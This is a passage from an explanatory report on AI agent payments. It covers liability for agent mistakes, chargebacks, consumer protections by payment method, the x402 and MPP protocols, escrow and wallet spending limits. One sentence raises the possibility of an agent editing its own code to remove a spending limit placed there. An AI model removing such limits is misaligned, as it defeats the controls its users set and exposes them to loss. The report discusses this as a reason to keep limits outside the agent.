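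Wagman doubts that the industry will settle liability through private standards, because each company would prefer that another bear the loss. One attempt is a white paper that the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards and Meta planned to discuss in June, according to FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026). Meta has a direct interest in the answer because it has its own AI agent. Representative Bill Foster said he worried about whether there was enough legal certainty for cases where an agent's payment goes wrong, according to Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Insurers could also price the risk more easily if a clear rule established who bears it.

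### What would easier refunds cost?

Letting users charge back any purchase that their agent got wrong would protect them, but sellers would bear much of the cost. Suppose a shop pays $50 for shoes that it sells for $80. If the user returns them, the shop might lose $10 in handling but can sell them again. If the user wins a chargeback and keeps the shoes, the shop loses the $50 pair and perhaps a $20 dispute fee. At a profit of $30 a pair, it has to sell three more pairs to recover the $70.

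Easier refunds would also attract people who regret a purchase and blame the agent. Banks have warned about possible fraud claims when an agent uses a customer's card, according to Global News, but this warning is about future claims. Estimates of how many chargebacks are false deserve some caution when they come from companies that sell software for fighting chargebacks, since those companies benefit from high figures.

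American Express's conditions should discourage some false claims. The user can't invent a different instruction afterward, because the agent has to send the intent. A dishonest user also usually has to return the goods, though this requirement is a weaker deterrent when the purchase can't be returned. For example, a user who no longer wants to attend a concert could point out that the agent failed to book an aisle seat, even if they hadn't cared much about the seat.

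Agents could also increase the number of disputes. A user now has to notice a mistake, find the order and complain to the bank, and many people probably don't bother over $15. An agent could compare every delivery with the order and file a dispute within seconds. Some of these would be valid claims that people now don't pursue, but the bank and the seller would still have to answer them. If a bank employee needs 20 minutes for each claim, 10,000 extra claims would take more than 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people.

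A bank could refund small claims automatically instead of reviewing them, but that would encourage dishonest users to file more. It could also use software to review claims, which might work well for a duplicate charge but less well for a complaint that a hotel wasn't "near the beach". Nobody knows yet how much agents will increase the number of disputes.

An American Express spokesperson told Kubinec that the developer kit will instead reduce disputes and chargebacks, because only verified agents will receive payment credentials and American Express will authenticate cardholders first. Sellers will also be able to share the contents of the basket, which could help resolve disputes. These measures may well reduce complaints from people who don't recognize a purchase. But American Express is promoting its own product, and a promise to pay for agent errors gives customers a new reason to report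 them, even if the reports never become chargebacks.

### Will sellers block agents?

A seller that expects to lose money on orders from agents can refuse to accept them. Amazon and United Airlines have restricted some agents, but this isn't good evidence that disputes lead sellers to do so, because a seller may have other reasons, such as wanting customers to visit its own website.

Banks can block agents too. JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with credit cards that customers give them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A seller willing to accept an agent's order may therefore not get paid. The bank may still accept agent tokens, which hide the real card number from the agent.

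In research by American Express, 83% of US businesses saw an opportunity in AI-led shopping (Bacudo, 2026, *American Express unveils playbook for AI-led shopping*). American Express benefits if shops accept agents. Businesses that see an opportunity also haven't necessarily agreed to pay for agents' mistakes.

Sellers can also protect themselves without blocking agents. Businesses that sell through ChatGPT Wallet keep control of their prices and returns, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). An airline could offer agents only refundable fares, which would have cost the family more but protected them. A shop could instead make all its sales to agents final, so the user would bear the loss or, under a scheme like American Express's, the issuer would.

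Who pays affects where agents can shop. If American Express credits the customer for nonreturnable shoes and the shop keeps its $80, the shop has little reason to turn agents away. If the shop had to refund the $80 itself, it might accept agents only for goods it can easily resell.

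## What if the agent uses a business card, bank transfer or stablecoin?

Consumers who pay by card have more ways to recover money than most other buyers. Companies that pay by card have fewer than consumers do. Anyone who pays by instant bank transfer or stablecoin (a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) can't start a chargeback.

Sometimes the agent chooses the payment method. Card networks fund their protections with fees that sellers pay, so other methods may be cheaper. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may use these methods, which could benefit consumers at first but leave them worse off later if something goes wrong.

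### Business cards

Many agent cards belong to companies. Ramp sells its Agent Cards to businesses, and Stripe lets platforms issue commercial cards for business expenses or consumer cards for personal purchases.

Regulation E doesn't protect a running club that gives its agent a debit card, because the rule covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If a thief uses the card number, federal law doesn't cap the club's loss or set a deadline for the bank to investigate.

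Regulation Z also exempts most business credit, so a club with a credit card can't make the federal claim that a consumer could make over a missing lamp. But the $50 cap on unauthorized use still applies to business credit cards. The main exception is that an organization that gets ten or more cards from one issuer for its employees can agree to bear more of the loss. It isn't clear whether ten cards for ten AI agents would count, since software isn't an employee. The issuer might argue that the cards are for the employees who run the agents.

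In the UK, a payment provider can also agree with any business larger than a micro-enterprise that several of the rules on unauthorized payments won't apply.

The card networks' dispute grounds generally still apply, so the club can ask its issuer for a chargeback if a lamp never arrives or a shop charges twice. Stripe suggests letting an agent compare each final charge with the authorized amount and open a dispute if the difference is too large. Stripe sends the dispute to the card network only after the agent submits it.

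The issuer's contract matters more for a business than for a consumer. Visa's zero-liability policy excludes some commercial cards, and a contract may make the company responsible for anyone it gives a card to. Some corporate cards include insurance against misuse by employees, but the insurance typically requires the company to dismiss the employee, which makes little sense for an AI agent.

### Instant bank transfers

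Instant transfers, such as those on FedNow and RTP in the US or Faster Payments in the UK, usually reach the recipient within seconds. They don't have the gap between authorization and settlement that gives a card user time to cancel. Once the money arrives, the recipient can withdraw it or send it elsewhere. The sender's bank can ask for it back, but the recipient usually has to agree.

Regulation E still applies to US consumers' transfers. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate a reported error, or up to 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime. But the regulation has the same gaps as it does for debit cards, and transfers have no card network chargebacks to fill them, so the user generally has no claim against the bank for the missing lamp.

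US businesses have less protection. Under state laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank can usually hold a business to a transfer if it passed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. If the club's agent logs in with the right credentials, the transfer will probably pass that procedure.

In the UK, payment providers have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities that fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer within the country since October 2024. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the provider can usually deduct up to £100. A consumer who pays a fake shop £120 might therefore get back only £20, and one who pays £80 might get nothing.

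These rules cover fraud, not ordinary disputes with a genuine seller, so they don't help if the agent orders the wrong size. They apply when someone deceives a *consumer* into paying, so if the fake shop deceived only the agent, the bank could argue that the consumer doesn't qualify.

### One x402 payment, step by step

x402 is an open standard that lets software pay for a single web request, without an account or a checkout page. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed it and then contributed it to the x402 Foundation, which launched in April 2026. Coinbase's own x402 service has processed more than 100 million transactions.

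Suppose the running club's agent needs weather data for a race. The sample quote in x402's *Payment Schemes* asks for 1,000 units of USDC, a dollar stablecoin. Each unit is a millionth of a dollar, so the price is a tenth of a cent. The payment then follows the sequence Coinbase describes:

1. The agent requests the data without paying.
2. The server returns the web status code 402, "Payment Required", with the price, the seller's address and the accepted payment options.
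3. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount and recipient, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached. Nobody can change the amount or recipient without invalidating the signature.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a service that checks and submits payments, to verify the payment. Coinbase's facilitator also screens both parties against US sanctions lists.
5. The server prepares the data.
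6. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, usually within about a second.
7. The server sends the agent the data and confirms the payment.

The payment becomes irreversible at step 6. If the server fails at step 5, the money normally doesn't move. But the agent receives the forecast only at step 7, so it can't check it before the payment is final, and the facilitator checks only the payment. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues call this general problem "payment–service decoupling" in *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*.

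The agents in *Agent Money Benchmark* paid through x402, so nobody could reverse their duplicate payments. Coinbase warns that a buyer may also pay twice if a technical delay leaves a payment pending and the agent signs a new one. Resending the same signed payment is safe.

Consumer law offers little certainty for stablecoin payments. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed applying Regulation E to some of them, but it withdrew the proposal that May. Stripe's *Stablecoin Payments* (2026) tells sellers that these payments can't be reversed and don't support disputes.

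For US buyers, the payment method makes a large difference when a thief or a seller is at fault:

| Payment method | A thief uses the credential | The $120 lamp never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit card | The user owes at most $50 | Chargeback, or a claim under Regulation Z |
| Business credit card | At most $50, unless the exception for ten or more employee cards applies | Chargeback |
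| Business debit card | Depends mainly on the issuer's terms | Chargeback |
| Instant transfer from a consumer account | Regulation E limits the loss if the user reports it in time | Generally no claim against the bank |
| USDC through x402 | No chargeback, and uncertain legal protection | A refund only if the seller agrees or a court orders it |

If the agent orders size 9 instead of size 10, the payment method matters much less, because the buyer mainly depends on the shop's return policy however they paid. A card would have a clear advantage only if its issuer promised to cover agent errors, as American Express has.

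### Cards and stablecoins in one protocol

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe developed with the blockchain company Tempo, follows a similar sequence to x402 but also accepts cards. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues considered it the most operationally mature of the agent payment protocols they studied.

The example in Stripe's *MPP* charges $0.50 per request and can accept either a card or a stablecoin. Card payments use a Shared Payment Token, which lets the agent charge the customer's card within set limits. If the agent pays by card for a report and receives an empty file, the dispute would typically go through the provider's existing process, according to MPP's *Frequently asked questions*. A stablecoin payment for the same file would be final. A user who wants the right to dispute must therefore restrict how the agent pays as well as how much it spends.

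Cards aren't available for the smallest purchases. Stripe's *Machine payments* lists a minimum of $0.50 for a card and $0.01 for a stablecoin. MPP also offers sessions, in which the agent deposits money once and signs a small voucher for each request. The server later collects the total, and a request can cost as little as $0.0001.

MPP's *Refunds* describes sessions as having a "built-in refund mechanism", but it returns only money the server hasn't claimed. If the agent deposits $10 and the server claims $3.20, the agent gets $6.80 back. Even if the results were useless, the agent can't recover the $3.20 unless the seller refunds it.

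### Refunds, escrow and wallet limits

Sellers can already refund stablecoin payments, and on Coinbase and Stripe they can do this through the same systems they use to take payments. But a dishonest seller can refuse to send the money back.

Escrow is meant to solve this by holding the money before the seller gets it. Shopify explains that blockchain payments lacked the separate authorization and capture steps of a card payment. The Commerce Payments Protocol on Base, a blockchain, adds them. In May 2026, the x402 project merged a specification for a similar arrangement.

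Coinbase opened its business checkouts to AI agents in August, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents*. When an agent pays, Coinbase holds the money in escrow but starts to capture it as soon as it receives the authorization, without waiting for the goods to arrive. In Coinbase's guide to charging for web requests, the server delivers only after the payment is complete. This escrow makes the payment more orderly but doesn't protect the buyer from a seller who never delivers.

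Coinbase has a separate service that lets marketplaces and other large platforms capture, void or refund agents' payments. Platforms have to complete onboarding with Coinbase first. A marketplace could presumably wait for delivery before capturing the money.

With longer escrow, someone has to decide when the seller gets paid. The x402 developers argued about who that should be before merging the specification. One reviewer asked how a buyer could claim a refund and suggested that the facilitator control the escrow. A1igator (2026), in *Add authCapture scheme specification*, objected that this would require too much trust in the facilitator and prevent buyers and sellers from choosing independent arbiters. A1igator also acknowledged that a long hold is better for the buyer but makes an honest seller wait for the money.

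Other designs that might resolve such disputes are mostly less established:

- **An evaluator agent.** Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents, holds a payment until another agent decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. This is in use, but only on that platform. Mao and colleagues warn that an attacker could target the evaluator.
- **An independent arbiter.** x402r has a system in which an agent can pay into escrow and file a dispute. It runs on a test network, so it doesn't yet protect real purchases.
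- **A hold that expires.** Polygon describes a hold in the user's wallet that returns the money if nobody captures it in time. The company is still looking for partners to help develop it. The hold would help if a seller forgot to capture the payment, but a dishonest seller would capture it promptly.

Wallet limits are already in use and don't require anyone to settle a dispute. Coinbase lets developers cap each payment and the total over a rolling period, and restrict which sellers the agent can pay. The software also reserves the money before each payment. Coinbase offers these controls only in TypeScript, so Python developers need another way to limit spending.

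The location of the limit also matters, because an agent that can edit its own code might be able to remove a limit set there. Fireblocks, which provides digital wallets to companies, keeps its spending rules outside the agent's code. The simplest hard cap is to keep little money in the wallet, as with the balance behind the club's cards.

### Ten thousand payments of one cent

The strongest argument for final payments is that tiny purchases aren't worth disputing. At $20 an hour, one cent pays for less than two seconds of a person's time, so nobody will spend ten minutes recovering it, and no bank could afford to investigate the complaint. A seller who doesn't face chargebacks can also accept payments that would be too small for a card.

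A subscription may even be riskier than paying per request, because the user might have to spend $100 before finding that the data is useless. With one-cent payments, the agent can stop after the first few bad results and leave the rest of the money unspent.

If an agent with $100 in its wallet buys 10,000 property records for one cent each and 2% are useless, the user loses $2. A dispute process would add almost no protection, and the $100 cap is more than enough.

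But the mistakes may not be independent. If all the records come from one seller whose database is fake, the user can lose the whole $100, even though no single loss was worth a complaint. A buyer who had paid $100 by card for the whole database could file one dispute because the product didn't match its description. Splitting the purchase into 10,000 final payments removes that option, and a dishonest seller might split it for this reason.

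The agent can limit the loss by checking the data after every 500 records and stopping if they look wrong. A fake database then costs about $5 instead of $100. This works for empty files and obvious nonsense, but not for false records that look plausible. For those, the user's only remaining protection is the spending cap, which has to apply to the whole task rather than renew each day.

A cap also doesn't stop the seller from cheating other people. A seller who takes one cent from each of a million agents makes $10,000, and probably none of the buyers complains. Card networks monitor how often buyers dispute a seller's charges and can penalize sellers with too many disputes. Coinbase's directory of x402 services, the Bazaar, lists a service after a successful payment but doesn't check whether the service's answers are correct. Coinbase says it has no way to delist a service, though services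 that lose traffic fall in the rankings.

The argument for final payments becomes weaker as purchases get larger. If a dispute takes ten minutes, it costs the user about $3.33 in time. With a 50% chance of winning, a dispute is worthwhile only for purchases above about $6.70. By that estimate, a buyer loses very little by giving up the ability to dispute a one-cent payment, but quite a lot if the payment is $100.

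Companies are already extending x402 to larger purchases. *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet* (Roberts, 2026) describes PayBox, a wallet that lets Claude and ChatGPT users pay for flights and shopping through x402. Users can limit purchases to less than $100 or require a notification before each one, but Roberts found it unclear how PayBox would handle mistaken or fraudulent purchases. A $99 payment to a fake shop would fit within that limit, and the agent would lose the full amount at once, with no chance to stop after the first cent.
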